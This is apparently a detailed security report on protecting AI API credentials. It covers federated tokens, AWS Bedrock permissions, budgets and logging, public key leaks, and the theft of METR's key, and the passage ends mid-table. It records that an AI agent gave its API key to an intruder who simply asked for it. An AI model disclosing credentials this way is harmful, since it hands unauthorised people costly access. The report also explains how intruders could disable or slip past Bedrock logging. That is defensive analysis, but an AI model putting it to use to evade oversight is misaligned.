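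Anthropic promises more in its launch announcement, which says that the customer's audit logs record every exchange and every request under the service account. Denied exchanges usually appear in the authentication history with a reason, such as a subject that didn't match. Anthropic's *Query the Activity Feed* adds that activities become searchable within a minute and stay available for six years. But Anthropic's *Audit della Piattaforma Claude per la conformità API*, which introduces the interface for reading that feed, states that the feed does not log use of the models, and that logging begins only when the customer has it enabled. This is hard to reconcile with the announcement unless individual requests appear in another log. A customer who expects to need records of these requests should make a test request and look for it in the logs before an incident.

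### Whether customers can turn API keys off

Adopting federation doesn't disable API keys at either company. Anthropic presents this as a convenience, since customers can move one program at a time.

Anthropic's *Authentication* describes a policy that sets a maximum lifetime for new keys. Once an administrator turns it on, the console no longer offers "never" as an expiry option. A key's expiry is fixed at creation, so the policy presumably doesn't affect existing keys that never expire. Anthropic's documentation doesn't describe a setting that disables all API keys. *Get effective organization settings* lists dozens of settings without one, but this is weak evidence because the list also omits the maximum lifetime policy.

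OpenAI has had a setting called "Disable user API keys". In a 2025 forum post, *Clarification on “Disable user API keys” in OpenAI Organization settings*, a customer who had turned it on reported that existing keys did not appear to be disabled, and asked whether the setting only prevented new ones. The description quoted in the post covers keys that belong to users but doesn't mention keys that belong to service accounts, the kind an unattended program should use.

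OpenAI customers that automate the administration of their organization also need to keep at least one static key, because OpenAI's interface for managing an organization doesn't accept federated tokens. This has to be an administrator key, which is the most damaging kind to lose. Anthropic accepts federated tokens for administration and rejects API keys for managing federation rules.

### What the shorter life is worth

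In the loss model from the opening section, moving from a static key to an access token replaces the time until revocation, d + v, with the token's lifetime T. Neither provider's exchange returns a refresh token, so a thief who copies only the access token cannot renew it. With the same invented spending rates, no cap and the same 61 hours from leak to revocation, the largest losses are:

| What the thief has | Loss at $500 an hour | Loss at $5,000 an hour |
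|---|---|---|
| Static key | $30,500 | $305,000 |
| OpenAI token from the GitHub job (5 minutes) | $42 | $417 |
| Anthropic token from the GitHub job (10 minutes) | $83 | $833 |
| Anthropic token with the longest lifetime (24 hours) | $12,000 | $120,000 |
| Control of a program that can renew one-hour tokens | $31,000 | $310,000 |

Temporary tokens also make credential theft less likely, because the repository's settings no longer contain a key for an intruder to find and developers have no key to paste into a chat message. A token found in last month's log has already expired. The owner doesn't have to rotate keys by hand, a step that is often skipped.

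The case in the last row is slightly worse than the theft of a static key. If the thief can request tokens until the owner shuts off the rule after 61 hours, the last token may work for another hour. A spending cap still helps, because federated requests count toward the limits of the project or workspace they run in.

### Intruders who can request new tokens

The claims describe where a job came from and what started it, but not what its code does. If the insurer's test job installs a software package that an attacker has tampered with, the attacker's code runs inside a job that satisfies the narrow rule. That code can obtain new identity tokens until the job ends. Since a job sets the audience of its tokens, the code could also obtain tokens for any other service that trusts the same job, such as the company's cloud account.

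Someone who takes over a developer's GitHub account can do more, because they may be able to start matching jobs at will. Google's *Cloud Threat Horizons* report for the first half of 2026 describes such a breach. Attackers with a stolen GitHub token abused the OpenID Connect trust between a company's GitHub account and its Amazon cloud account. They gave themselves administrator rights in the cloud account, then copied and destroyed data. The cloud account was already set up to trust GitHub's identity tokens, so the attackers didn't need to forge one.

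The damage in such a case depends on what the service account is allowed to do. A thief who got into the insurer's test job could run up a bill under the "workspace:inference" scope but could not read uploaded files or create new keys. OpenAI's mappings cannot include administrative permissions. Anthropic's rules can grant administrative access, but according to *Manage WIF with the Admin API*, a person must create any such rule in the console, and a program admitted under it cannot create another like it. The program can still manage the organization's members, invitations and workspaces, so an intruder who controlled it would have other ways to keep access. A company that uses this option should keep the program in a separate repository that few people can change.

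In September 2026 Google reported a theft of identity tokens from build systems. A thief who gets only the identity token has to exchange it before it expires, which for GitHub's tokens is about five minutes after issue. By default, Anthropic also accepts each token only once if it carries a unique identifier, as GitHub's tokens do. A stolen copy is therefore useless at Anthropic once the job has exchanged the token. If the thief exchanges it first, the job's own attempt fails and the authentication history shows that someone reused a token.

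That entry would be a valuable warning, but it is easy to dismiss because, as Anthropic notes, reuse usually comes from a program that retries with the same token after an error. Administrators who tire of these failures can turn off the reuse check, which removes the protection from every rule that relies on the same issuer.

The access token is still a bearer credential at both companies, so whoever holds it can generally use it. Restricting its use to the insurer's own network addresses would stop a thief elsewhere from using it, though this is easier for a server the insurer runs than for a job on machines that GitHub shares among many customers. OpenAI's certificate option helps only partly. It requires a program to present an accepted certificate with every request, but OpenAI doesn't bind the token to a particular certificate. A thief with the token would therefore need a certificate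 too, though perhaps not the one used to obtain the token. OpenAI also doesn't check certificate revocation lists during the exchange, so it may still accept a certificate that the issuer has revoked.

### Old keys beside the new method

The most common failure is an unfinished migration. Anthropic's software libraries check for an API key in the program's environment before they check the federation settings. If the insurer sets up its rule correctly but leaves the old key in place, the test job keeps using the key. Every request succeeds, so nobody has a reason to check. Codex, by contrast, chooses federation over an API key whenever either of the two federation settings is present.

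In Anthropic's migration procedure, the administrator sets up federation while the key still works and runs a command that shows which credential the program is using. The administrator then removes the key from every place that supplies it, runs the command again, and only then deletes the key at Anthropic. If the insurer skips the deletion, anyone who copied the key earlier can still use it, even though the insurer's own programs have all moved to tokens. The loss is still r × (d + v), and d may be longer because the insurer believes it has stopped using keys. The risk is greater with Anthropic's oldest type of key, which belongs to a workspace rather than a person and keeps working after its creator leaves the company. The newer types stop working when the organization removes the user or service account behind them.

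An organization that deletes all its API keys at the model provider may still have a permanent secret elsewhere. Anthropic gives the example of a static cloud credential that can request identity tokens. A thief who copies that credential from a developer's laptop can request an identity token from the cloud platform, exchange it for a temporary access token at the model provider, and repeat this whenever a token expires.

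## Amazon Bedrock: permissions, spending alerts and logs

A company that runs its programs on a cloud platform can often rent models there too, and control access to them with the permissions system it already uses. Amazon Bedrock is the model service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and offers models from several companies, including Anthropic. Suppose the insurer moves its claims assistant to Bedrock. The assistant's server already has an identity in the insurer's AWS account, so it needs no key from a model provider. The permissions, bill and logs are in the same account, which is convenient for an administrator but means that a thief with an administrator's credential could tamper with all of them.

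### Who may call which model

A role in AWS is an identity that has permissions but no password or permanent key. When the assistant's server takes on a role, AWS gives it temporary credentials. A policy attached to the role lists the permitted actions and the resources they apply to. In words, the assistant's policy might say: allow this role to send requests to one named Claude model in the Frankfurt region. (A region is a group of data centers in one area.)

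The insurer can also set a service control policy, which applies to every account in its AWS organization. This policy limits what the policies inside each account can grant, for example by denying all Bedrock calls outside the European Union, but grants no permissions itself. A call succeeds only if the role's policy allows it and the service control policy doesn't block it. As in Vault, an explicit denial in either policy overrides any permission.

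| Request | Role's policy | Organization-wide policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant calls the named model in Frankfurt | Allows | Permits | Runs |
| Assistant calls a different model in Frankfurt | Doesn't mention it | Permits | Refused |
| Assistant calls the named model in Virginia | Doesn't mention it | Denies | Refused |
| Administrator with full Bedrock permissions calls a model in Virginia | Allows | Denies | Refused |

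Bedrock can also receive a request in one region and run the model in another, through what AWS calls a cross-region inference profile. The assistant's policy would block this because it covers the model only in Frankfurt. An administrator who wants the extra capacity has to permit the other regions.

### Role credentials and Bedrock API keys

A program with role credentials signs each request with a secret key instead of sending the key. However, a thief who copies the key from the server can sign requests elsewhere until the key expires.

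Some packaged software can't sign requests and requires an API key instead. Bedrock offers short-term and long-term keys for this software, and both are bearer credentials. AWS's *Securing Amazon Bedrock API keys* recommends role credentials wherever possible, then short-term keys, and long-term keys only when neither will work.

| | Role credentials | Short-term API key | Long-term API key |
|---|---|---|---|
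| Lifetime | Up to 12 hours | Up to 12 hours, or until the session that made it ends | One day to indefinite |
| Works for | Any AWS service the role may use | Bedrock only, in the region where someone made it | Bedrock only |
| Identity behind it | The role | The identity that made the key | A permanent user account |
| AWS records its creation | Yes | No | Yes |
| How to stop it | Revoke the role's sessions | End the session, or deny that identity the use of API keys | Deactivate or delete the key |

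Creating a long-term key in the Bedrock console also creates a user account, with a name such as "BedrockAPIKey-0g21". This account has no password and can't log in to the console, but AWS attaches a standard policy to it that allows model calls and some actions in AWS's encryption, computing and permission services. The API key can't use those other services, but another type of credential could if someone later added one to the account. AWS suggests replacing the standard policy with a narrower one. The command for deleting a key leaves the account in place, so an administrator should delete the account too.

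AWS's sample log of a key being created shows a requested lifetime of 36,500 days, about a century. Wiz, a cloud security company, called the new keys surprising in *A new type of long-lived key on AWS* because AWS had spent years developing short-term alternatives. Soon afterwards, in September 2025, AWS added policy conditions that restrict how long new keys last and which kinds are allowed (AWS, 2025). An administrator can use them to refuse any long-term key with a lifetime over 90 days. AWS checks these conditions when a key is created, so administrators need to search separately for century-long keys that already exist.

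AWS cannot list short-term keys or block their creation, because the user's own computer generates them from an existing session. An administrator can only deny their use. Bedrock now has two web addresses for model calls, the older bedrock-runtime and the newer bedrock-mantle, and each has its own permission for API keys. AWS's original advice on blocking keys covered only the older permission. A company that followed it should block the newer one too, or keys may still work at the bedrock-mantle address.

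### Quotas, alerts and spending limits

Bedrock limits how many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) an account can use per minute. According to FinOps Weekly's *AWS Updates 2026-05-29* (2026), AWS now displays separate input and output limits for each model at the newer address. Bedrock immediately rejects requests that exceed these quotas, but the quotas limit the rate of use rather than the total cost.

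In an invented example, a model costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and the account may use 2 million input and 200,000 output tokens per minute. A thief who uses the whole quota spends $9 a minute ($6 on input and $3 on output), which is $540 an hour, or $32,940 over the 61 hours of the earlier weekend example. Quotas apply separately to each model and region, so a thief who can call five such models in four regions could spend 20 times as much. The assistant's narrow policy prevents this increase, so it limits the bill as well as access.

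AWS's *Central observability and governance for Amazon Bedrock* explains that usage metrics show the number of calls and tokens in near real time. An alarm on these metrics only sends a notification, but the insurer can connect it to a small program that removes the role's permission to call models. AWS re:Post, Amazon's question-and-answer site for customers, puts the delay at 5 to 15 minutes, and 15 minutes of use at $540 an hour costs $135.

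AWS Budgets, which compares actual spending with an amount the customer sets, is much slower. AWS updates the figures up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart, and warns that spending can pass the threshold before the alert arrives. If the insurer sets a budget of $1,000, the thief passes it in less than two hours. If the next update comes 12 hours after the theft began, the thief has spent $6,480 by then. The total could be higher before the alert arrives, because usage also takes time to reach the billing data.

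AWS sends each alert for actual spending only once per budget period. If heavy but legitimate use triggers an alert on the 20th of the month, a theft on the 25th won't trigger it again. Setting more alerts at higher amounts reduces this problem. Alerts based on forecasts can repeat, but they need about five weeks of data before they work.

A budget can also trigger an action, such as attaching a policy that denies certain requests, automatically or after someone approves it. The examples in AWS's *Configuring budget actions* stop people from starting new servers, which would not block model calls. The insurer would have to write a policy that denies Bedrock calls and attach it to every identity a thief might use, or apply it to the whole account, and the action would still come as late as the alert.

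AWS also looks for unusual spending automatically, without a threshold set by the customer. In August 2026, AWS (2026) extended this service to other companies' models on Bedrock. Its alerts show which account, region and type of usage caused the increase, but don't stop the spending.

| Control | What it does to spending | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Token quota | Limits the rate | None |
| Alarm on usage metrics | Reports; can trigger the customer's own block | 5 to 15 minutes with a block |
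| Unusual-spending alert | Reports | Depends on billing data |
| Budget alert | Reports | Often 8 to 12 hours or more |
| Budget action | Can deny further requests | Same as the budget alert |
| Project spend limit | Pauses the whole project | Not stated; only some customers have it |
| Bedrock Gateway limit | Refuses further requests | None described; preview only |

The last two are new. AWS's *Create a spend limit in Amazon Settings* describes a monthly limit that stops everything in a project once costs reach it. For the insurer, that might include the claims database and the website as well as the assistant. If nobody acts within 90 days, AWS permanently deletes the project's data. An optional setting pauses the most expensive resources about four days before the project would reach its limit. Pausing a custom Bedrock model that runs on reserved capacity deletes the capacity and the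 model's weights, so the customer has to train the model again. AWS designed these limits mainly for experiments and learning. The project owner can remove a limit at any time, so a thief with the owner's credential could too.

Bedrock Gateway, announced on December 1, 2026, is closer to what the insurer needs. It sets a dollar limit for each user, group or role. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) reports that requests stop before reaching a model once the limit is used up, and that AWS logs every change to a limit. *AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls* (Kelly, 2026) says administrators can impose the block, so it might not be automatic in every setup. The gateway is in a restricted preview. A customer who gets access should check that the assistant's credentials can't call a model without going through it.

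Until then, customers have to build their own limits for individual users. AWS re:Post's *How to Enforce Per-User Spending Limits on Amazon Bedrock* describes two versions. One uses billing records, costs about $3.50 a month and has a delay of about an hour. The other uses the prompt log, costs about $15.50 a month and works in near real time.

### The call log and the prompt log

AWS records model use in two logs. CloudTrail, the audit log for the whole AWS account, records who called which model, when and from where. Model invocation logging records the prompts and answers. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* states that model invocation logging is off by default.

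| | Call log | Prompt log |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model calls at the older address | On by default | Off by default |
| Model calls at the newer address | Off by default, extra charge | Not available |
| Caller, time and model | Yes | Yes |
| Network address | Yes | No |
| Prompt and answer | No | Yes |
| Token counts | In an extra entry for streamed answers | Yes |
| Where the customer can store it | Can be another account | Same account and region only |

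The newer address leaves a serious gap in logging. AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail* explains that customers must turn on logging of model calls there and pay for it. With default settings, a thief with a stolen credential that works at that address could run models without either log recording each call, though the spending would still appear on the bill. A company that doesn't use the newer address can deny access to it across the organization. A company that does should turn on the logging and update its log searches, since searches for only the older service's name will miss these calls.

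Calls to agents and document collections hosted on Bedrock are also not logged by default, even though an agent may do far more than answer a question.

### One log entry

AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* includes a sample entry for a single model call. These are its most useful fields.

| Field | Value | What an investigator learns |
|---|---|---|
| `userIdentity.type` | IAMUser | A permanent user account made the call, not a role |
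| `userName` | userxyz | Which account |
| `accessKeyId` | Begins with AKIA | Which credential; this prefix marks a permanent access key |
| `eventTime` | 2023-10-11, 21:58:59 UTC | When |
| `eventName` | InvokeModel | The caller asked a model for an answer |
| `awsRegion` | us-west-2 | The Oregon region received the call |
| `sourceIPAddress` | 192.0.2.0 | The network address it came from |
| `userAgent` | Boto3, macOS, Python 3.9.6 | The caller's software, as reported by that software |
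| `modelId` | A Stable Diffusion image model | Which model |
| `responseElements` | null | Nothing about the answer |
| `requestID` | A unique identifier | How to find the same call in other logs |

The insurer's assistant should use a role, run in Frankfurt and call a Claude model. This entry records a permanent key requesting images in Oregon from a Mac. An investigator could see that none of these details fit the assistant, and could identify the key to revoke. If the caller had used a Bedrock API key, the entry would also contain a field called `callWithBearerToken`.

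The CloudTrail entry doesn't show the prompt, the image or the cost. The user agent is easy to fake, and the network address may belong to a relay the caller rents. For streamed answers, CloudTrail adds a second entry once the answer is complete. AWS's example shows 18,694 input tokens and 356 output tokens. Both entries have the same event name, so anyone who counts them without checking the event type will count each streamed call twice.

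As with an API key, the log entry doesn't identify the claims handler, because every handler's calls appear under the assistant's single role. The cost reports have the same limitation. AWS notes that when a company sends all its calls through a shared gateway, the reports may show only the gateway's role.

The simplest solution is for the assistant to save Bedrock's request ID in its own log, next to the handler's session. It could also start a separate role session for each handler, with the staff number as the session name, which then appears in AWS's logs. Or it could attach a label to each request, and the prompt log would keep the label. But the assistant supplies the names and labels, so an intruder who controls its server could make requests appear to come from any handler.

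### Protecting the logs

The prompt log would contain whatever claims handlers send to the model, including medical reports, bank details and possibly passwords pasted into questions. Anyone who can read the log can read thousands of customers' information in one place, so it needs permissions at least as strict as the claims database's. AWS doesn't write Bedrock API keys to the call log, but when call logging is on, the newer address copies request labels into that log unchanged, which makes labels unsafe for secrets.

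Logging prompts and answers also takes up storage. If the assistant handles 50,000 requests a day and each prompt and its answer total 40 kilobytes, the log grows by 2 gigabytes a day, or 730 gigabytes a year. Keeping prompts for 30 days and the much smaller call log for several years saves money and reduces the private data at risk. However, an investigator who learns of a theft after two months can see that the calls happened but not what the thief asked.

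An administrator's credential can turn off the prompt log with one request. Bedrock keeps running models without the log, whereas Vault stops handing out secrets when none of its audit devices can write. Someone who uses a stolen cloud account to run models therefore has good reason to turn off the log first. The same credential could also stop CloudTrail from delivering its long-term copy of the call log, but AWS's built-in history would still show the last 90 days of account changes and ordinary model calls, including the request that turned logging off.

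The usual protection is to send logs to a separate AWS account that the assistant's administrators can't change. This works well for the call log, but AWS delivers the prompt log only to the same account and region, so the insurer has to copy it to the separate account. An intruder may be able to delete entries before they are copied or stop the copying.

Write-once storage prevents anyone from changing or deleting a stored log until a set date. In its strictest mode, even the account's owner can't override this. It protects existing entries but doesn't ensure that AWS writes new ones. It also prevents the insurer from deleting a customer's medical details that should never have been logged, so a long lock suits the call log better than the prompt log.

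To cover the remaining gap, the insurer can have AWS alert its security staff whenever someone changes the logging settings or creates a long-term Bedrock key. GuardDuty, AWS's threat detection service, can also flag suspicious combinations of actions, such as a user logging in from a new location and removing a model's content filters. The alerts should go to people outside the affected account, because an intruder with administrator rights can delete the alert rules too.

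The insurer can also use its organization-wide policy to block everyone except one rarely used role from changing the logging settings. Someone who steals an ordinary administrator's credential then can't disable the logs. The policy doesn't restrict the organization's management account, which controls the policy, so the insurer should run no programs in that account and give very few people access to it.

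## API keys exposed in public code and web pages

Many credentials leak without an attack. Suppose a developer at the insurer pastes an API key into some code to get it running, and later uploads the project to a public GitHub repository. Anyone can now copy the key. It stays exposed even if the developer deletes the line, because the repository keeps earlier versions of the code.

### Millions of secrets on GitHub

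GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding exposed credentials, scans public commits (saved sets of changes to a project) on GitHub. According to GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), developers added 28.65 million new secrets to public commits in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. Of these, 1,275,105 were for AI services, an increase of 81%.

About 55% of the findings came from detectors that look for one provider's format, such as a fixed prefix at the start of a key. The rest came from generic detectors, which look for random-looking strings and use the surrounding code to judge whether they are credentials. Harmless text can look random too, so GitGuardian filters the generic findings with a machine-learning model. It also applied the model to its data back to 2021 to make the years comparable. For some services, it then sends the provider a request to check whether a credential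 still works.

The total of 28.65 million therefore counts strings that GitGuardian believes are credentials, not credentials it has confirmed as working. The total also grew more slowly than public commits, which rose by 43%, so the number of secrets per commit fell by about 6%. Secrets for AI services grew faster than commits, but some of that growth may come from better recognition. GitGuardian added 105 detectors in 2025, many of them for AI services, and acknowledges that the new detectors identify secrets it might once have counted as generic.

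Settings files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data, are a newer source of leaks. These files often contain the credential for the tool, and GitGuardian found that popular setup guides tell users to put it there. Users who publish the file with their code also expose the credential. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in such files and confirmed that 2,117 of them worked.

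GitGuardian also retested old leaks and reports that 64% of the secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026. The share was 77% for secrets from 2025, so most revocations seem to happen in the first year. These percentages probably leave out keys that providers disabled within seconds, which would have failed the first check, so the share for all leaks would be lower.

### Do AI coding assistants leak more secrets?

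GitGuardian found a secret in 3.2% of public commits that named Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as a co-author, compared with 1.5% of all public commits.

The assistant may not be the cause of this correlation. For much of the year, Claude Code commits had about twice as many lines as other commits. If 100 lines of ordinary code contain a secret 1.5% of the time, 200 lines would contain one about 3% of the time at the same risk per line. Beginners may also both rely more on assistants and know less about handling keys, and more than half of GitHub's active developers in 2025 made their first commit that year. A new application that connects to five services also has more keys to leak than a small correction to an old program.

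Secrets in Claude Code commits peaked at 31 per 1,000 commits in August and fell to 13 by December, about the same rate as in human commits. GitGuardian links the fall to a new Claude model released in late September. But the number of Claude Code commits grew from 22 in January to 2.16 million in December, so the people using the tool had changed too.

GitGuardian's published yearly average of 3.2% is higher than its figure for the worst month, 3.1%, so the company must have calculated the two differently. Researchers could test the assistant's effect by giving the same developers similar tasks with and without it.

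### Keys in finished web pages

Searching source code misses keys that developers add to a website only when they build it. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) therefore examined about 10 million websites as a browser loads them. They used September 2025 data from HTTP Archive, which opens popular sites and records every file each page fetches, including files requested by other scripts. They searched the home pages with TruffleHog, an open-source scanner, and tested the matches for 14 services with harmless requests, such as asking AWS which account a key belongs to.

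The scanner produced about 2 million matches, of which 1,748 were valid credentials. Nearly all the false matches were 40-character strings, such as tracking identifiers, that looked like GitHub tokens. Counting matches without testing them would have overstated the number of valid credentials more than a thousandfold. For OpenAI, the scanner found 1,037 possible keys, of which 181 still worked. The true number of exposed credentials is probably higher, since the scan covered only home pages and 14 services.

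JavaScript files accounted for 84% of the exposures. Before releasing a site, developers usually run a build tool that combines many scripts into one file, called a bundle. In the insurer's source code, a script might refer to a key only by a name such as `MODEL_KEY`, with the value stored safely on the server. If someone configures the build tool incorrectly, it replaces the name with the actual key in the bundle that every visitor downloads. A scan of the repository would miss the key because the source code contains only its name. One company told the researchers that it had mistakenly put `PUBLIC_` in front of a token's name, which made its build tool include the token in the bundle.

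Some of these credentials gave access to private code and cloud services. The 119 GitHub tokens opened 9,720 repositories, 4,270 of them private. One set of AWS credentials belonged to a bank that regulators consider critical to the world's financial system, and gave full control over several services, including the one that stored the bank's other secrets. A developer of software for drone radio transmitters believed that an exposed token could only read public code, but checked and found that it had full access. A thief could have used it to alter the software that manufacturers install in their devices.

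The credentials had been public for an average of 12 months, ranging from one month to five years. Demir and colleagues calculated this by searching older copies of the same pages for the credentials found in September 2025. The sample omits keys that leaked and stopped working before then, so a typical leak may be shorter. But the credentials in the sample were still exposed when measured, so their full exposure averaged more than 12 months.

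The researchers then emailed the affected organizations and reached 71% of the sites they tried to contact. They checked the websites and the credentials every day for two weeks and once more after almost six months.

| | Before the emails | After 14 days | After 172 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials still on a website | 1,405 | 706 | 1,019 |
| Credentials still valid | 1,175 | 865 | 660 |

(The starting numbers differ, probably because some services blocked the researchers' validity checks.)

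Half of the exposures disappeared within two weeks, but only 26% of the valid credentials stopped working. The study had no comparison group that went without emails, but in the older data only about 10% of credentials had disappeared in the first month of exposure, so the emails probably caused most of the removals. Demir and colleagues attribute the later increase on websites to accidental re-exposure, which could happen if a company fixes the bundle by hand and then rebuilds the site with the old settings. More than half of the initially valid credentials still worked after 172 days, and anyone who had saved an old copy of the page could use them.

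### Blocking, scanning and automatic revocation

When a developer uploads a commit, GitHub can search it for known credential formats and block the upload before a key becomes public. GitHub's *What is push protection?* explains that this is on by default for users who upload to public repositories. The developer can override the block by choosing a reason, such as "I'll fix it later". Unless an administrator has also turned on push protection for the repository, the override produces no alert, so the organization's security staff might never learn of it.

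GitHub also scans material that is already public, including comments and wikis. According to GitHub's *Secret scanning partner program*, GitHub sends each match to the provider that issued the credential, with the address of the page where it appeared. GitHub signs the message so that the provider can recognize a forged report. The provider decides what to do, but GitHub advises treating every reported secret as compromised. OpenAI joined the program in June 2021, when GitHub (2021) announced that detecting and disabling a key would take a few seconds in total. When GitHub reports a Claude key, Anthropic also deactivates it and emails the owner, according to Anthropic's *API Key Best Practices*.

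For these keys, automatic revocation reduces d + v in the loss formula from days to seconds. At $5,000 an hour, a thief can spend about $14 in ten seconds.

Scanners work best when a provider designs its keys to be easy to recognize. GitHub recommends a unique prefix, a long random part and a checksum, which is a short value calculated from the rest of the key. If the checksum doesn't match, the scanner can discard the string without contacting the provider. New AI companies often get this protection late. GitGuardian cites the 113,000 DeepSeek keys it found in 2025 as an example. GitHub began blocking Mistral AI's keys by default only in August 2026, according to its *Secret scanning coverage updates* (2026). It blocks only the newest formats of each provider's keys because older formats cause more false alarms, according to its *Supported secret scanning patterns*.

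| Defense | When it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking an upload | Before the key is public | Unknown formats, overrides, keys added by a build tool |
| Scanning public repositories | After the upload | Keys on other websites |
| Revocation by the provider | After someone reports the key | Keys nobody has found |
| Scanning the finished website files | Before the site's release | Unknown formats and disguised keys |

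OpenAI says it immediately disables any key it detects on the public internet or inside a published app. The 181 working keys in *Keys on Doormats* were ones it had not detected. A volunteer project called KeyDrop scans the wider internet for keys that issuers have missed and reports them to the issuers. Consumer Reports' *KeyDrop Scans The Web for Publicly Exposed API Keys* notes that OpenAI, Google and Stripe work with the project on automated reports, while Amazon asks researchers to send emails, which takes longer for everyone.

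### Why owners leave exposed keys working

Revoking a key can stop a company's own programs that use it. The same key may be in a build system, several repositories and a contractor's settings, and often nobody has a list of all the places. GitGuardian analyzed data that malicious software had collected from 6,943 infected computers and found that each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine. If the insurer revokes the key before replacing every copy, its assistant may fail during the working day.

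The usual advice is therefore to create a new key, install it everywhere, check that everything works and only then disable the old one. Google gives these steps for Gemini keys, and GitHub's *Secret scanning* (2024) suggests replacing a GitHub token before reporting it for revocation. A thief can keep using the old key until then. If the replacement takes six hours, a thief spending $500 an hour can add $3,000 to the bill, and one spending $5,000 an hour can add $30,000. If the key is already public and has no spending cap, disabling it immediately and accepting a short outage will often cost less. Giving each application its own key makes the decision easier because revoking one affects only that application.

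AWS told Consumer Reports that it may apply a quarantine policy to an exposed key, which restricts the key without interrupting the customer's systems but may leave some access open. GitGuardian's software can deactivate a leaked Claude key for a customer, but it needs an Anthropic administrator key to do so, according to GitGuardian's *Claude API Key*. The customer therefore has to trust the software with a more powerful credential than the one that leaked.

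Other owners don't see the exposure as urgent. Some organizations told Demir and colleagues that their keys were safe to publish because the keys allowed only limited actions, but several of these keys had broader permissions. In about 14 replies, organizations said they already knew about the exposure. One developer had disguised the keys to stop scanners from flagging them.

An alert can also reach someone who doesn't act on it. In 2025, an employee of xAI, the company behind the Grok models, published on GitHub an API key that gave access to unreleased models. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that GitGuardian alerted the employee on March 2, but the key still worked 59 days later, on April 30, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team. The repository disappeared a few hours after that. GitGuardian's chief executive, Eric Fourrier, said that some of the models appeared to have been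 trained further on data from SpaceX and Tesla.

### Google's map keys and Gemini

Some keys are public because their issuer said they could be. For more than a decade, Google told developers that the API keys for services such as Google Maps were not secrets. These keys identified the project to bill, and Google showed developers how to paste them into web pages.

These keys could later become credentials for Gemini, Google's AI model. Suppose the insurer published a map of its branches in 2022 using a key with no restrictions. In 2025, an employee turns on Gemini in the same Google Cloud project. The map key now works for Gemini too, because an unrestricted key covers every service enabled in its project. Nobody has changed the key, and Google doesn't send a warning. The asterisk in Vault's policies carries the same risk of granting access to things added later.

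Leon of Truffle Security, which makes the TruffleHog scanner, described the problem in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* in February 2026. The company searched a public archive of web pages from November 2025 and found 2,863 working Google keys that also gave access to Gemini. A stranger with one of these keys could read files the owner had uploaded to Gemini and run models at the owner's expense. The archive stores pages without running their scripts, so the search would have missed keys that scripts add when a page loads.

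Truffle Security had reported the problem to Google on November 21, 2025. Four days later, Google replied that the behavior was intended. The researchers then sent examples from Google's own websites, including a key that had been public since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed. On December 2, Google reclassified the report as a bug, and it soon began blocking the exposed keys from Gemini.

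Some customers received large bills. In *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*, a post on Google's developer forum, a family tire shop in Brazil reported a $14,000 bill from a key it had published for Maps. A team of three developers in Mexico wrote on Reddit that someone had used their stolen key to generate images and text with Gemini. That key may or may not have been created for Maps. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* reports that, by the team's account, the charges reached $82,314.44 in 48 hours, compared with its usual $180 a month. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* adds that, according to the team, Google had not offered to reduce the bill.

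If the account is accurate, the thief spent about $1,715 an hour, a rate between the two invented for the earlier examples. A strict $2,000 cap would have stopped the spending after about 70 minutes.

Google has since changed how Gemini keys work. On May 7, 2026, it began blocking unrestricted keys that had long been unused, and it announced that Gemini stopped accepting all other unrestricted keys on June 19. New keys from Google AI Studio, its website for developers, belong to a service account and work only with Gemini by default. Google planned to start rejecting every older type of key in September 2026. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) concludes that these changes fix the main flaw, because turning on Gemini no longer changes what an old map key can do.

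The new keys are also easier to protect. In April 2026, GitHub began blocking uploads that contain Google keys tied to a service account (GitHub, *Secret scanning pattern updates and product improvements*, 2026). Blocking the older type would be harder, since many of those keys are in public code for good reason. But the new keys are still bearer credentials, so anyone who steals one can use it, and Google notes that requests made with them don't appear in the service account's usage figures. An administrator who watches only those figures would miss the theft and should also check the Gemini usage and billing records.

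## The API key stolen from METR

The theft from the developers in Mexico raised their monthly bill about 455-fold, according to Maruccia, and a jump that large is hard to overlook. In March 2026, a thief stole about seven times as much model use from METR, a nonprofit that tests how capable and dangerous AI models are. METR took three weeks to notice because its staff use models so heavily that the thief's requests looked ordinary. On August 31, METR (2026) published an account of this theft and a second incident from May.

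### How the thief got the key

A METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal server rented from Amazon. The researcher had deliberately made the server's control page reachable from the internet, behind a Google login. The server held an API key for METR's account with a model provider.

The app was "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI model wrote most of it from plain-language instructions, and it contained a fault that silently turned off the login check. This kind of failure, known as failing open, is easy to miss because the app still works for its owner. Vault instead fails closed when it can't write its audit log, refusing requests, so users soon notice the problem.

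The page stayed open for several days. METR suspects that the thief found it through certificate transparency lists, which are public records of the certificates websites use for encrypted connections. The lists help site owners spot fraudulent certificates, but anyone can also search them for words related to AI agents and find new sites. Keeping the address private would therefore have given the researcher little protection.

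The thief asked an agent on the server for its API key and got it, a weakness of any agent that can read its own key. The stolen key was enough to run models, but the thief also added an SSH key, a credential for logging in to the server directly, which could have kept working after the researcher repaired the page.

Over three weeks the thief used credits worth about $600,000. That is $28,571 a day, or $1,190 an hour. The thief in Mexico spent faster, but for only two days. (These are averages. METR gives no daily figures, and it doesn't say what the thief did with the models, though there is a market for stolen access.)

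AI companies give METR access and tokens for its evaluations, research and engineering. The developer of the models the attackers used had granted the credits for free, so METR didn't have to pay for them, though the developer still had to run the models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* therefore treats the $600,000 as the credits' commercial value and not as a direct loss.

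### Four classes of data and credentials

METR sorts its data, and the credentials that open it, by how much harm a leak would do.

| Class | Data | Credentials |
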